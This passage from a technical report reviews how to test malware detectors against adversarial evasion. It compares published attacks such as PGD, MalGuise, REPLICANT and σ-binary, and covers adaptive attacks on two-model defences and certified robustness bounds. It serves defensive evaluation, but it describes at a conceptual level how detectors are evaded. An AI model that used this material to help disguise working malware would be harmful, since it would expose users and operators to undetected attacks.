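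Later results for detectors that read raw bytes were more encouraging. Lucas, Pai and colleagues hardened MalConv against three white-box attacks that edit real programs (*Adversarial Training for Raw-Binary Malware Classifiers*, 2023). IPR replaces instructions with equivalent ones, Disp moves blocks of instructions elsewhere in the file and fills the gaps, and Kreuk adds bytes at the end. For each version of the detector, they recalculated the threshold that gives an FPR of 0.1%, then ran each attack five times on the same 100 malware files.

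Training on an attack lowered its ASR, in the best case, from 90% to 5% for Disp, from 26% to 6% for IPR and from 84% to 30% for Kreuk. These results all belong on the diagonal because each attack was used in both training and testing, although IPR and Disp could make up to 200 passes through each file in testing and at most 10 in training.

Training also gave some protection against other attacks, whose success rates fell by up to 65%. Training on a single pass of Disp reduced the success rate of IPR by 26% and that of Kreuk by only 6%. These reductions are presumably relative, since IPR succeeded on only 26% of files before training. Training on ten passes lowered both success rates by at least another 20%.

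Lucas and colleagues attribute this to similarities between the attacks. Disp rearranges code, as IPR does, so training on even one pass of Disp helps against IPR. In later passes, Disp also optimises the bytes it inserts to make the file look benign, as Kreuk does.

Training on the same kind of change that an attack makes isn't enough if the changes are chosen at random. Training MalConv on random Disp changes lowered the ASR of Disp only from 90% to 78%, while training it on changes chosen to evade the detector lowered the ASR to 13%.

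They also trained one detector on all three attacks, and it resisted each of them almost as well as the best detector for that attack. This is a sensible way to harden a detector, but it leaves none of the three attacks for testing whether protection carries over to new ones. Their detector trained on "Greedy", a method that overwrites the most influential bytes without keeping the program intact, is a better test of that. All three real attacks were new to this detector, and it gained some robustness against each.

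Lucas and colleagues averaged the results of five repetitions of each attack, which estimates how often a single run succeeds. But an attacker who can run a partly random attack five times needs only one success. If an attack succeeds on a file in one run out of five, the average counts the file as 20% evaded, while the per-sample worst case over the five runs counts it as fully evaded.

### The wrong choice between two Android detectors

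Bostani and colleagues tested their hardened Android detectors with PK-Greedy, which uses full knowledge of the model, and EvadeDroid, which uses only its verdicts. Each attack started from 1,000 unaltered malware samples that the detector caught. Some results for neural networks are below. The limit is the maximum number of features that the training attack and the test attack could each change.

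| Feature list | Training attack | Limit | Gain against PK-Greedy | Gain against EvadeDroid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin | PK-Greedy | 50 | 63.6 | 0.3 |
| Drebin | JSMA | 50 | 59.3 | 48.4 |
| Drebin | PGD | 50 | 32.6 | 27.6 |
| Drebin | EvadeDroid | 80 | 0.0 | 17.7 |
| Drebin | JSMA | 80 | 36.3 | 50.9 |
| RAMDA | PK-Greedy | 90 | 63.2 | 31.0 |
| RAMDA | EvadeDroid | 50 | 86.0 | 84.8 |

The gains appear to be the hardened network's robust accuracy minus the undefended network's, in percentage points. The caption of the published chart fits this reading, since it describes them as "gained from" adversarial training, but the text calls the same figures robust accuracy. The two readings probably differ little. Bostani and colleagues chose limits at which the two attacks succeeded most often, so the undefended network should have had little robust accuracy to subtract.

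Against PK-Greedy, the network trained on PK-Greedy gains 63.6 points and the one trained on JSMA gains 59.3, so a developer who tested only with PK-Greedy would prefer the first. Against EvadeDroid, however, the network trained on PK-Greedy gains almost nothing, while the one trained on JSMA gains 48.4 points. Here, training on JSMA helped against both attacks that produce working apps, even though JSMA itself doesn't produce them.

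JSMA doesn't have this effect on every model. When Bostani and colleagues used it to harden a linear model on the Drebin features, with a limit of 100 changes, the model gained 0.4 points against each attack. Hardening the same model with PGD produced gains of 46.1 and 49.0 points. So how widely protection carries over depends on the model as well as the training attack.

Protection against attacks not used in training also depends on the feature list. On the Drebin features, training on EvadeDroid gave no protection against PK-Greedy, but on the RAMDA features it gave more protection than training on PK-Greedy itself, although at a different limit. The RAMDA list is much shorter, so two attacks on it are more likely to change the same features. Bostani and colleagues checked this by counting how often each feature changed during training and during the test attacks. For the RAMDA network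 trained on EvadeDroid, many of the features changed most often in training were also among those both test attacks changed most often.

Testing with PK-Greedy doesn't replace testing with EvadeDroid, even though PK-Greedy has full knowledge of the model and EvadeDroid doesn't. That knowledge helps an attacker choose among the available changes, but it doesn't make more changes available. Bostani and colleagues found that hardening helped less against EvadeDroid than against PK-Greedy for most networks trained on PGD with the Drebin features. They measured the share of an attack's original success that hardening removes, so this result doesn't prove that EvadeDroid had the higher ASR.

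### No protection between PGD and MalGuise

Li and colleagues found that training on one attack gave almost no protection against another when the two had less in common. At both sizes of change, PGD evaded both of their detectors trained on MalGuise every time, just as it evaded the undefended detector. At FPRs of 1% and 2%, MalGuise succeeded against nearly all the detectors trained on PGD about as often as against the undefended one, or more often.

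The paper attributes this to a difference in how the two attacks change the image that the detector reads. PGD alters every pixel slightly, while MalGuise makes large changes in a few places. The paper concludes that robustness is a property of a "model-threat pairing" and not of the model alone.

Training on MalGuise clearly did not help against PGD, which had an ASR of 100% afterward. The evidence on whether training on PGD helps against MalGuise is weaker. MalGuise succeeded on only about 13% of samples against the undefended detector, so training on PGD could have lowered its ASR by at most about 13 points. Training on PGD might also have helped with less obvious malware outside the common malware set.

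These results also show that the per-sample worst case can hide an improvement. MalGuise (clean), one of the two detectors trained on MalGuise, had an ASR of 5.1% against MalGuise and 100% against PGD. Its worst case over both attacks is 100%, the same as for the undefended detector, even though hardening helped against MalGuise. The PGD attacker needs full knowledge of the model, while the MalGuise attacker needs only its scores, so an operator who keeps the model secret cares mainly about the MalGuise attacker. Testers should therefore calculate a separate worst case for each kind of attacker.

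### REPLICANT and a weaker training attack

McFadden and colleagues compared two training attacks that add pieces of code from benign apps to malware. Both attacks had full knowledge of the detector and chose from the same 3,143 pieces, but they searched differently. REPLICANT is an agent that learns by trial and error which pieces to add. APG, the researchers' version of PK-Greedy, picks pieces one at a time according to how much each should help.

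McFadden and colleagues hardened seven Android detectors with each of two attacks separately. In each of 15 rounds, they attacked the current detector, added the successful samples to its training data and retrained it. They then tested both sets of hardened detectors with both attacks. The table gives the ASRs, averaged over ten seeds and two training years. All seven detectors use the Drebin features, including the network called RAMDA, which is distinct from the feature list of the same name.

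| Detector | Trained on REPLICANT, tested with REPLICANT | Trained on REPLICANT, tested with APG | Trained on APG, tested with REPLICANT | Trained on APG, tested with APG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear SVM | 9.8% | 10.1% | 99.9% | 100.0% |
| SecSVM | 8.9% | 9.3% | 48.4% | 49.3% |
| Random forest | 1.9% | 3.7% | 77.4% | 7.8% |
| DeepDrebin | 7.2% | 17.2% | 12.1% | 13.6% |
| RAMDA | 16.0% | 14.0% | 86.9% | 19.6% |
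| HCC | 18.2% | 51.2% | 25.7% | 46.6% |
| DRMD | 7.6% | 8.8% | 86.4% | 12.2% |
| Mean | 9.9% | 16.3% | 62.4% | 35.6% |

On average, REPLICANT succeeded about six times as often against detectors trained on APG as against those trained on REPLICANT. The attack used in training is a poor test of a detector's robustness. For example, the random forest trained on APG had an ASR of 7.8% against APG but 77.4% against REPLICANT.

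Detectors differed widely, so the averages are a poor guide to choosing one. DeepDrebin, a plain neural network, resisted both attacks fairly well whichever one it trained on. Training the linear SVM on APG didn't even protect it from APG. After training on REPLICANT, HCC, another neural network, had an ASR of 51.2% against APG, far above the average of 16.3% and slightly higher than after training on APG.

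The table only gives bounds on the per-sample worst case. Averaging the higher of the two ASRs for each detector gives a lower bound of 16.6% after training on REPLICANT and 65.7% after training on APG. Adding the two mean ASRs gives an upper bound of 26.2% after training on REPLICANT. The worst-case ASR is therefore much lower after training on REPLICANT than after training on APG, however much the successes of the two attacks overlap.

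McFadden and colleagues attribute the result to the variety of the training samples. APG makes the same choices every time, so each round of training covers a small set of changes. REPLICANT tries many combinations while it learns, and the developers keep every successful sample from that process, not just those the finished agent would produce. REPLICANT may also have supplied more samples in total, so a test with the same number from each attack would show more clearly how much variety matters.

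Training on REPLICANT also lowered F1 on unaltered apps more than training on APG did. In the first test month, the mean F1 was 80.4% for the undefended detectors, 77.3% after training on APG and 74.8% after training on REPLICANT. Readers can't tell from F1 how much of the fall in ASR came from the detectors flagging more apps in general.

### New pieces of code

In a second experiment, McFadden and colleagues hardened the detectors with half of the pieces of code and gave the attacker access to more. They tested each detector first with the half used in training and then added another tenth of the full collection at a time, until the attacker could use all of it. The ASRs for REPLICANT, averaged over the seven detectors, were:

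| Training attack | Attacker has the training half | Attacker has the full collection |
|---|---|---|
| REPLICANT | 8.7% | 91.3% |
| APG | 49.5% | 96.1% |

Training on REPLICANT remained better throughout, but its lead shrank from about 41 points to 5. An attacker with the full collection evaded both kinds of detector almost every time.

The attacker's larger collection can't by itself explain most of the increase, though it might help against any detector. The ASR was 9.9% when the attacker had the full collection and the detectors had also trained on all of it. The attacker had the same choices in both cases, but the detectors differed in whether they had seen those choices in training.

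The added pieces, like the old ones, were all code from benign apps. The experiment is therefore closer to the test with separate pools of benign programs than to a test with a different kind of attack. That makes the result more worrying, because attackers can obtain new benign code much more easily than they can invent a new method.

### Later retraining

Regular retraining on new malware can undo earlier hardening. McFadden and colleagues followed detectors over three years. For ordinary retraining, they labelled the 400 apps from each month that the detector was least certain about. In another version, they also attacked the malware collected each month and added the adversarial samples to the training data.

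| Detector | Mean F1 | ASR, attacker with full knowledge | ASR, attacker who sees only verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended, never retrained | 26.7% | 99.9% | 93.9% |
| Undefended, ordinary retraining | 49.8% | 98.2% | 88.5% |
| Hardened, never retrained | 29.5% | 0.1% | 0.4% |
| Hardened, ordinary retraining | 47.9% | 19.4% | 20.6% |
| Retraining with new adversarial samples | 49.0% | 0.6% | 0.8% |

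Ordinary retraining raised the hardened detectors' F1 from 29.5% to 47.9% but also raised the attack success rate from nearly zero to about 20%. Adding new adversarial samples each month prevented almost all of the increase in attack success rate and gave a slightly higher F1.

The ASRs in this table come from agents that weren't updated as the detectors changed, so they can't be compared with the 9.9% in the earlier table. Like a replay, they show only whether a detector still resists an old attack. Testers should therefore rerun all the tests in the cross-attack table after retraining, at least for the versions that operators plan to keep in use for some time.

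### How far robustness carries over

Training on one attack can help against another. Most of the detectors trained on REPLICANT resisted APG well without training on it, and training on Disp helped against both IPR and Kreuk. Li and colleagues' conclusion that robustness is a property of a model-attack pair is therefore too strong if it means that training on one attack never helps against another.

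A more varied training attack can give broader protection, as McFadden and colleagues argue, but their evidence mostly concerns attacks that use the same changes as the training attack. When the attacker had new pieces of code, even the broadly trained detectors failed about nine times out of ten.

The overlap between the changes made in training and those made in the test explains more of these results than either view does. Protection carried over between REPLICANT and APG, which use the same pieces of code. It also carried over between EvadeDroid and PK-Greedy on the RAMDA feature list, where they change many of the same features, but not on the much longer Drebin list. Almost no protection carried over between PGD and MalGuise, which produce very different changes.

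Overlap isn't a complete explanation, because HCC remained vulnerable to APG after training on the same pieces of code. Overlap is also easier to recognise after a test than to predict. A developer can estimate it by counting the features each attack changes, as Bostani and colleagues did, but the estimate doesn't replace the test.

### Choosing held-out attacks

A held-out attack should differ from the training attack in more than its name or its settings. PGD with more steps or a larger limit is still PGD, and a test with it measures the effect of the attack budget. Attacks can differ in the changes they make, in how they search for those changes and in what they know about the detector. Varying one of these at a time helps to explain a failure. For an Android detector hardened with PK-Greedy, testers could use:

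- REPLICANT with the same pieces of code, which changes the search method
- PK-Greedy with code from other benign apps, which changes the material
- an attack that edits a part of the app that PK-Greedy leaves alone, which changes the kind of alteration
- an attack that sees only verdicts and also uses new material, as many real attackers would

If the ASR is low in the first test and high in the second, the detector has probably learned to recognise particular pieces of code, and training on more varied material might help. If the ASR is high only in the third test, the developers need to add another kind of attack to the training.

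An attack that chooses changes at random is a useful addition and takes few resources to run. A more elaborate attack that does no better adds little to a test. McFadden and colleagues tested random choice against undefended detectors, where attacks received only the verdicts and were limited to 20 queries per sample. It succeeded on 59.4% of samples on average, compared with 56.6% for EvadeDroid, 65.2% for APG and 78.8% for REPLICANT.

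Each held-out attack must also work against the undefended detector, or the test can't measure improvement. In the same study, when the attackers prepared on a separate detector of the same type as their target, APG succeeded on only 25.2% of samples against the undefended DRMD, while REPLICANT succeeded on 90.2%. A tester who used only APG would have underestimated how much DRMD needed hardening.

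Developers can also bias the result on a held-out attack without training on it. If they harden ten versions of a detector and keep the one with the lowest ASR against EvadeDroid, that ASR is no longer a fair estimate for unfamiliar attacks, because EvadeDroid influenced the choice. They should use one held-out attack to choose between versions and save another for a single test of the final detector. The report should give the per-sample worst case over the held-out attacks alone, as well as over all the attacks, so that a good result on the training attack can't improve the held-out figure.

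When few attacks are available, developers can leave each one out in turn. With three attacks, they train a detector on each pair, test it with the third, and then train the final version on all three. The results estimate how the final version would handle a fourth attack, but only if that attack resembles the others about as much as they resemble one another. This takes three extra rounds of training, which can be slow. One pass through the training data took Lucas and colleagues one to ten days, even with more than 140 workers producing adversarial samples in parallel.

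## Attacks aimed at the defence, and certified bounds

A measured ASR is only a lower bound on the highest rate an attacker with the same budget could reach, because another attack might succeed where the tested one failed. Suppose an attack succeeds on 90% of malware before hardening and 20% after. The highest reachable rate is then somewhere from 90% to 100% for the undefended detector and from 20% to 100% for the hardened one. The measured improvement is 70 points, but the true change could be anything from an improvement of 80 points to a loss of 10.

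Testing with more attacks, and counting a sample as evaded if any of them succeeds on it, can raise the lower bound on the true attack success rate (ASR). Goodfellow (2018), in *New CleverHans Feature*, warns that the highest ASR of any single attack can understate the true rate by almost 100 points. If each of 100 attacks succeeded on a different 1% of the samples, the highest single ASR would be 1%, but the worst-case rate would be 100%. Adding attacks helps little, however, if none of them suits the defence.

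### Oblivious and adaptive attacks

An oblivious attack ignores the defence, while an adaptive attack is designed to defeat it. The difference matters most when the defence adds a component to the detector. PAD-SMA, the Android detector from the earlier comparisons, has a second model that looks for altered files. An oblivious attacker tries to fool only the first model, while an adaptive one tries to fool both.

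Let m be the first model's malware score minus its benign score. The second model flags a file when its suspicion score s exceeds a threshold τ. An oblivious attack needs only m < 0, but an adaptive attack also needs s ≤ τ. Suppose τ is 0.6. An oblivious attack might lower m from 2 to −5 but raise s to 0.9, so the second model flags the file. An adaptive attack might stop at m = −0.1 and s = 0.55, which evades both models.

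σ-binary, the attack that Jafari and Shameli-Sendi developed, looks for such a file by minimising a sum:

$$\max(m,\,-\kappa_1)\;+\;C\cdot\max(s-\tau,\,-\kappa_2)\;+\;\frac{\text{features changed}}{d}$$

Here d is the total number of features, and κ₁ and κ₂ are small margins. Once the file is past one model's threshold by its margin, that model's term stops falling, so the search can make further progress only by evading the other model or using fewer changes. C sets the weight given to the second model. If C is too small, the attack ignores the second model, and if it is too large, the attack never gets past the first, so the attack tries several values for each sample.

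Jafari and Shameli-Sendi tested five detectors that have a second model in both ways, using 3,104 malware samples with no limit on the number of changes. KDE and DLA look for unusual activity inside the first network, DNN+ adds an extra class for altered files, and ICNN has the same two-model design as PAD-SMA but without adversarial training. All five treat flagged files as malware.

| Detector | ASR, oblivious | ASR, adaptive |
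|---|---|---|
| KDE | 91.75% | 100% |
| DLA | 94.17% | 100% |
| DNN+ | 61.37% | 100% |
| ICNN | 97.91% | 100% |
| PAD-SMA | 3.32% | 94.56% |

Almost no attacks evade PAD-SMA in the oblivious test. Adversarial training greatly improved the second model, since ICNN has the same design as that model and stops hardly any of these attacks. But the test gives little evidence of how PAD-SMA would fare against an attacker who knows that the second model exists. Carlini and colleagues call resistance to an oblivious attacker a bare minimum and see no justification for studying that attacker as a threat.

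They also argue that a test should assume the attacker knows how the defence works, because developers can't expect to keep the method secret. A defence may depend on a small secret, such as a key, if the secret is easy to replace and attackers can't work it out by sending queries. The keyed scrambling that Google added to Magika in Gmail is acceptable if its key meets both conditions.

### What the first tests of PAD-SMA missed

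Li, Cui and colleagues (2023) tested their own defence, PAD-SMA, with adaptive attacks. In *PAD*, they reported that it still detected at least 83.45% of attacked malware in the Malscan collection under 27 attacks. The adaptive tests included 15 attacks that used gradients, but 11 of these were PGD, variants of it or combinations of those variants, so the test was less varied than it would appear from the number of attacks.

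Jafari and Shameli-Sendi used the same collection and repeated several of the attacks. The three PGD variants in the table measure step size differently. Roughly, ℓ1 concentrates each step on one feature, ℓ∞ moves all features by the same amount, and ℓ2 is in between. Mimicry copies features from benign apps and needs only queries. The figures are the shares of malware that evaded both models, with those for the 2023 study calculated from its accuracy.

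| Adaptive attack on PAD-SMA | Li, Cui and colleagues | Jafari and Shameli-Sendi |
|---|---|---|
| PGD-ℓ1 | 15.13% | 69.14% |
| PGD-ℓ2 | 4.10% | 79.90% |
| PGD-ℓ∞ | 0.55% | 75.52% |
| Mimicry | 46.32% | 67.20% |
| σ-binary | not tested | 94.56% |

Most of the increase came from running old attacks more thoroughly. PGD-ℓ2's success rate rose by almost 76 points, and σ-binary added only about 15 more. The first study ran its iterative attacks for 100 to 500 steps, while the second used 10,000 steps, tuned each attack to the detector and converted the results to yes/no features more carefully. The two studies may not have attacked the same trained copy of PAD-SMA, but that seems unlikely to explain differences this large.

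The 2023 results already suggested that the gradient attacks on PAD-SMA weren't working properly. Mimicry, which doesn't use gradients, succeeded on 46.32% of samples when it could choose among 30 benign apps to imitate, while the best gradient attack reached only 16.55%. Li, Cui and colleagues reported this as an exception to the 83.45% and concluded that PAD-SMA was weak against Mimicry. But an attacker with full knowledge of the model can do anything that an attacker limited to queries can do, so the best gradient attack should have done at least as well as Mimicry. The best gradient attack did do better than Mimicry against the undefended network and the two detectors hardened only by adversarial training.

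Five other attacks had no effect on PAD-SMA. They alternate between the two models and try to do better against one without doing worse against the other. PAD-SMA detected 99.65% of malware under each of them, the same as without an attack. Four of the five left ICNN detecting less than 3%. Li, Cui and colleagues attribute PAD-SMA's result to the shape that their training gives the loss, but an attack with no effect on any sample needs checking before anyone counts it as evidence of robustness.

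SMA, the attack used to train PAD-SMA, evaded the detector slightly more often when it ignored the second model: 3.32% of samples succeeded in the oblivious test and 2.52% in the adaptive one. The adaptive attacker could have used the oblivious attack's successful samples, so the adaptive attack can't have searched well.

This kind of reversal is common in research on defences. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) got past thirteen defences published at leading machine-learning conferences, although the developers had tried to test them with adaptive attacks. Tramèr and colleagues chose the thirteen to illustrate different strategies, so the result isn't an estimate of how often defences fail. It does show that calling a test adaptive doesn't make it adequate. No single strategy would have worked against all thirteen, and they conclude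 that adaptive attacks can't be automated because each must be fitted to the particular defence.

Adversarial training has a better record. According to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), it still holds up in adaptive tests, though its protection doesn't extend to other kinds of attack and it lowers accuracy on unaltered inputs. The results for PAD-SMA fit this to some extent. With at most 10 feature changes, σ-binary succeeded on 36.34% of samples against PAD-SMA and 94.75% against ICNN. Hardening increased the number of changes needed for evasion, but it gave far less protection than the first tests suggested.

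### Files set aside for review

With a second model, the ASR also depends on how the tester counts the files that model flags. In the oblivious test of PAD-SMA, all 3,104 altered samples fooled the first model, and the second model flagged 3,001 of them. The other 103 evaded both. The ASR is 103 / 3,104 = 3.32% if flagged files count as detected, and 103 / 103 = 100% if the tester drops them from the count.

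The 3.32% is the share of malware that gets through if the operator blocks every flagged file. The 100% shows that the first model gave no protection by itself. It doesn't measure how much the second model helped, because it would be the same if the second model had flagged only one file.

What happens in practice depends on the reviewers. If N samples were attacked, E evaded both models, F were flagged, and reviewers catch a share c of the flagged malware, the share that gets through is:

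$$\frac{E+(1-c)\,F}{N}$$

With c at 100%, this is 3.32% for PAD-SMA. If reviewers have time for only half of the flagged files and release the rest, it rises to (103 + 1,500.5) / 3,104, or about 52%, even if they make no mistakes. Testers should therefore publish E and F separately, along with the share of ordinary benign files that the second model flags, because those files also take up reviewers' time.

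*Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* includes such a limit. Its second model ranks files by how much they differ from the training data, and in most of the experiments people examine only the 500 that differ most. The two collections of new files have 6,212 and 4,103 files, so reviewers see about 8% of one and 12% of the other. An attack succeeds if the classifier calls the malware benign and the file stays out of the top 500. An attacker can therefore succeed with a file that differs greatly from the training data, as long as at least 500 other files differ more.

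Carlini and colleagues recommend testing such systems at a range of review thresholds and plotting how performance on ordinary files changes. For malware, the same plot could show the FPR, the ASR and the share of files sent to review. The adaptive attack has to run again at each threshold because the threshold is part of the defence it targets.

### Signs that an attack went wrong

A gradient attack can fail even on a file that is easy to disguise. Many detectors convert their raw scores to a range from 0 to 1, and the computer may round the score of very obvious malware to exactly 1. Small changes to the file then don't change the score, so the calculated gradient can be zero and the attack has no direction to follow. σ-binary avoids this problem by using the raw scores.

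*Indicators of Attack Failure* (2021) describes automatic checks for such problems. One reports a failure if the gradient of the attack's loss at a sample is zero or can't be computed. Another evaluates the loss at neighbouring points. For a detector step without a usable gradient, Carlini and colleagues suggest that the attacker use a smooth approximation to calculate the gradient and the real step to calculate the verdict.

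Rounding to yes/no features can also undo a successful attack, as it did for the Carlini–Wagner attack on PAD-SMA. Suppose an attack evades a detector by raising ten features from 0 to 0.4. Rounding at 0.5 returns all ten to 0 and restores the original malware. Jafari and Shameli-Sendi instead sort the features by how far the attack moved them, flip them one at a time, and stop as soon as the detector classifies the result as benign.

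Their rounding method made a large difference even against the undefended network. The Carlini–Wagner attack succeeded on 100% of samples with their method and 49.45% with the next best one. A tester using the cruder method would have concluded that a network with no defence resisted about half the attacks.

Besides checking that extra steps no longer help, testers can look for several other signs, most of which come from the guide by Carlini and colleagues:

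| Sign | Probable cause | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| An attack without gradients does better than one with them | The gradients are missing or misleading | Examine the samples on which only the first attack worked |
| Random changes evade the detector where the attack failed | The search misses easy solutions | Start the search from those changes |
| A larger budget lowers the ASR | The attack makes changes that are too large or ignores part of the defence | Keep the best result of any permitted size |
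| An adaptive attack does worse than an oblivious one | The attack gives the two models the wrong weights | Try other weights and reuse the oblivious samples |
| The attack also fails on a similar undefended detector | The attack doesn't suit this type of model | Repair it before testing the defence |

For the random test, they recommend trying a few hundred thousand random changes on each of about a hundred inputs. They also recommend starting a gradient search from at least ten different random points, because a search can get stuck near its starting point. In the tests of PAD-SMA, PGD started from the unaltered file.

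*Empirical Analysis* has an example of the ASR falling with a larger budget. Its attack makes the same change to every malware sample. Beyond a certain size, larger changes were less successful against a combination of a classifier and CADE, a model that detects unfamiliar files, because the altered malware no longer resembled anything in CADE's training data. The ASR fell faster when the attacker had designed the change against a copy of the classifier than against a copy of CADE's network. The combined system wasn't safer against an attacker with a larger budget, who could have used the smaller change.

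An attack can pass all these checks and still be too weak. Carlini and colleagues say that their list is neither necessary nor sufficient, and that a useless defence could satisfy every item on it. The checks are good for finding bad tests, but passing them doesn't make the measured ASR an upper bound.

### Detectors that added content can't fool

Carlini and colleagues also say that an attack with no limit on the size of its changes should reach an ASR of 100%. If it doesn't, they conclude that the tester is applying the attack incorrectly. Nasr and colleagues found that their own attacks could eventually reach 100% every time against undefended models.

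Monotonic classifiers are a difficult case for this check. Adding a feature to a file can never lower the score they give it. In a detector that adds up weights, this means no weight can be negative. An attacker who can only add features will therefore have an ASR of 0% with any budget, even if the attack works correctly.

In the invented Android detector from the beginning of this report, adding a feature common in harmless apps lowered a malicious app's score from 0.9 to −0.2, below the threshold of 0. If the developer changes that feature's weight from −1.1 to 0, the malware still scores at least 0.9 no matter what the attacker adds.

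The change also causes false alarms. A real messaging app with the text-message permission and the harmless feature used to score 1.2 − 1.1 − 1.0 = −0.9. It now scores 0.2, so the detector flags it. A monotonic detector can't treat any feature as evidence that an app is harmless, and Li, Cui and colleagues note that such detectors tend to lose a lot of accuracy.

The protection also disappears if the attacker can remove features. On Android, for example, an attacker can hide some API calls by making them indirectly, although this adds other features that may help the detector. Developers could build a detector whose score never falls when features are removed, but if the score also never fell when features were added, it would be the same for every file.

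A tester can check an attack on a monotonic detector by temporarily letting it change any feature, even if the result would no longer be malware. The attack should then reach an ASR of 100%, provided that the detector classifies at least one possible list of features as benign. If the attack reaches 100%, the tester forbids removals again, and the ASR should be 0% by design. For a weighted sum, the tester can confirm this by checking that no weight is negative. The clean FNR is then also the exact FNR under any attack that only adds features.

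### Certified bounds

Most detectors don't have such a simple structure, but some methods can still prove that certain changes to a particular file won't alter the detector's verdict. The proof is called a certificate, and the largest number of changes it covers is the certified radius. If a piece of malware has a certified radius of 50 bytes, changing up to 50 of its bytes can't make the detector classify it as benign. An attack gives a lower bound on the ASR, and certificates give an upper bound.

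Not every proof about a defence is a certificate. Li, Cui and colleagues describe PAD as provable, but their main theorem concerns how closely the training attack approaches the strongest possible one. With T search steps and d features, the share of the gap in the attack's objective that may remain is at most:

$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{T}{d}\cdot c\right)$$

Here c depends on the shape of the two models and can't exceed 1. With 10,000 features and 100 steps, the bound is at least exp(−0.01), or about 99%. The guaranteed improvement is therefore at most about 1% of the gap, though the search may close much more in practice. The theorem also requires the attack's objective to have a single peak, and measurements on Malscan samples showed that this didn't fully hold. Even training against a perfect attack wouldn't prove that the finished detector resists it.

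**Randomised smoothing** can produce a certificate. For images, it usually means adding random noise to many copies of the input and taking a vote. For a program, the detector can instead hide most of the bytes at random in each copy. Let β be the chance that any one byte is hidden, and P the share of random copies that the detector classifies as malware.

Suppose an attacker replaces r bytes. The chance that all r are hidden in a given copy is β to the power r, and such a copy looks exactly the same as it would have without the attack. The replaced bytes can therefore affect at most a share 1 − βʳ of the copies. If the detector calls a file malware when more than a share t of the copies vote for it, the verdict can't change as long as:

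$$P-\left(1-\beta^{\,r}\right)>t$$

With P at 95% and t at 50%, the certified radius is 5 bytes if the detector hides 90% of the file, 59 bytes if it hides 99%, and 597 bytes if it hides 99.9%. Hiding more of the file increases the radius but leaves the detector less to read, which usually lowers P. If the detector deletes randomly chosen bytes instead of hiding them, the same bound also covers bytes that the attacker inserts or removes, because an inserted byte has no effect on copies from which the detector deletes it.

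The voting threshold must be calibrated like any other threshold. If an FPR of 1% requires 90% of the copies to vote "malware", the certified radius with 99% of the file hidden falls from 59 bytes to 5, so a certificate calculated for a simple majority would be wrong for the detector in use. Certified results also need to be reported with an FPR, because a detector that flags every file has an unlimited certified radius for all malware.

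P is also an estimate, since nobody can try every random copy. If the detector labels 970 of 1,000 copies as malware, the true P is at least about 95% with 99.9% confidence. Testers should use this lower figure, but the certificate still has a small chance of being wrong.

**Chunk voting** divides the file into separate chunks, classifies each one and takes a majority vote. Changing a byte can affect only the vote of its own chunk. Suppose a file of 1,000,000 bytes is divided into 100 chunks of 10,000 bytes, and 80 vote "malware". An attacker who controls 29 chunks can reduce this to 51, which is still a majority, so the certificate covers changes to any 29 chunks.

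How many bytes this represents depends on where they are:

| Change to the file | Largest change covered |
|---|---|
| Replacing one continuous block | 280,001 bytes |
| Replacing bytes anywhere | 29 bytes |
| Adding bytes at the end | 590,000 bytes |
| Inserting bytes at the beginning | 0 bytes |

Stating only that this detector is certified against 280,001 bytes would be very misleading, because the effect of a change depends on where the bytes are. A continuous block of 280,001 bytes touches at most 29 chunks, but 30 scattered bytes can touch 30. Bytes added at the end form new chunks, and 59 new votes for "benign" still leave the malicious votes ahead by 80 to 79. Inserting one byte at the beginning shifts every later byte, so it can change every vote.

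Real attacks make all these kinds of change. Kreuk, one of the attacks on MalConv, adds bytes at the end, which chunk voting handles well. IPR replaces instructions in many places and could easily touch 30 chunks. MalGuise can add 50,000 bytes to a program of this size, and whether the certificate covers that depends on where the bytes go and whether they shift other bytes.

Random hiding doesn't depend on position, but its radius is small compared with these edits. Nasr and colleagues misled Magika in 90% of cases by changing 13 bytes of a malware sample, well within a radius of 59. But many file formats have room for more than 1,000 freely chosen bytes. To certify 1,000 replaced bytes with P at 95% and a simple majority, the detector could read only about 600 random bytes of a 1,000,000-byte file at a time. For 50,000 replaced bytes, it could read only about 12, which is probably too few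 for any detector to recognise malware.

Studies usually summarise certificates as certified accuracy at a given radius, the share of test files that the detector classifies correctly and whose certified radius is at least that large. A study of evasion should calculate this for malware alone, because including benign files can raise the figure. One minus the certified share of malware is then an upper bound on the FNR under any attack the certificate covers.

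Suppose a hardened detector catches 900 of 1,000 malware samples, and 700 of those 900 have a certified radius of at least 50 bytes. An attack limited to replacing 50 bytes succeeds on 120 of the 900. The strongest possible attack at this budget would then have an ASR between 120 / 900 = 13% and 200 / 900 = 22%. The range reflects the remaining 80 samples, which may or may not have an evading version that the attack missed.

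These two bounds can prove an improvement, which two measured ASRs can't do. Suppose the same attack succeeds on 60% of the same 900 samples against the undefended detector. The true rate is then at least 60% before hardening and at most 22% afterwards, so hardening lowered it by at least about 38 percentage points. A better attack couldn't reduce that figure if it makes only the changes the certificate covers.

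The proof applies only to those 900 samples. Carlini and colleagues point out that a certificate for one set of inputs proves nothing about any other input. Next month's malware may therefore have smaller certified radii or none. They preferred provable methods where available, but in 2019 the estimated robustness of the best unproven defences was often orders of magnitude greater. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* found in 2026 that there was still no defence that satisfactorily combined proof, scale and practical robustness, although this finding was about systems that process several kinds of input, such as text and images, and not malware detectors.

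## Whether the attack produces working malware

An altered file that evades the detector is useful to an attacker only if it still does harm. If the attack has damaged the program so that it crashes on opening, misclassifying it as benign does no harm. An ASR that includes such files overstates the threat. It can also distort the measured effect of hardening, because attacks on a hardened detector may break more files than attacks on the original.

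### Four conditions for a realistic attack

Pierazzi and colleagues set four conditions for a realistic attack: available changes, preserved behaviour, plausibility and survival of preprocessing.

Available changes are edits that the attacker can make automatically to a real program. PK-Greedy, for example, can add code to an Android app but not remove any. An attack fails this condition if it leaves a yes/no feature, such as whether an app requests a permission, at 0.4, because no real app can have that value. An attack also fails if it marks 50 imported functions as present but gives the total number of imports as 30.

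Preserved behaviour means that the altered program still does what the original did. Edits can easily break a Windows program. Lucas and colleagues point out that changing one byte without regard to the others would probably make the whole file useless. Pierazzi and colleagues suspect that an earlier Android attack had a high failure rate because its edits could greatly change what an app does.

A program is plausible if it looks normal to a person who examines it. A torch app with code for booking flights might work and still make an analyst suspicious. Testers can rarely check plausibility automatically. It matters mainly when people review some of the files, because if a detector blocks or releases every file by itself, an implausible file can do as much harm as a plausible one.

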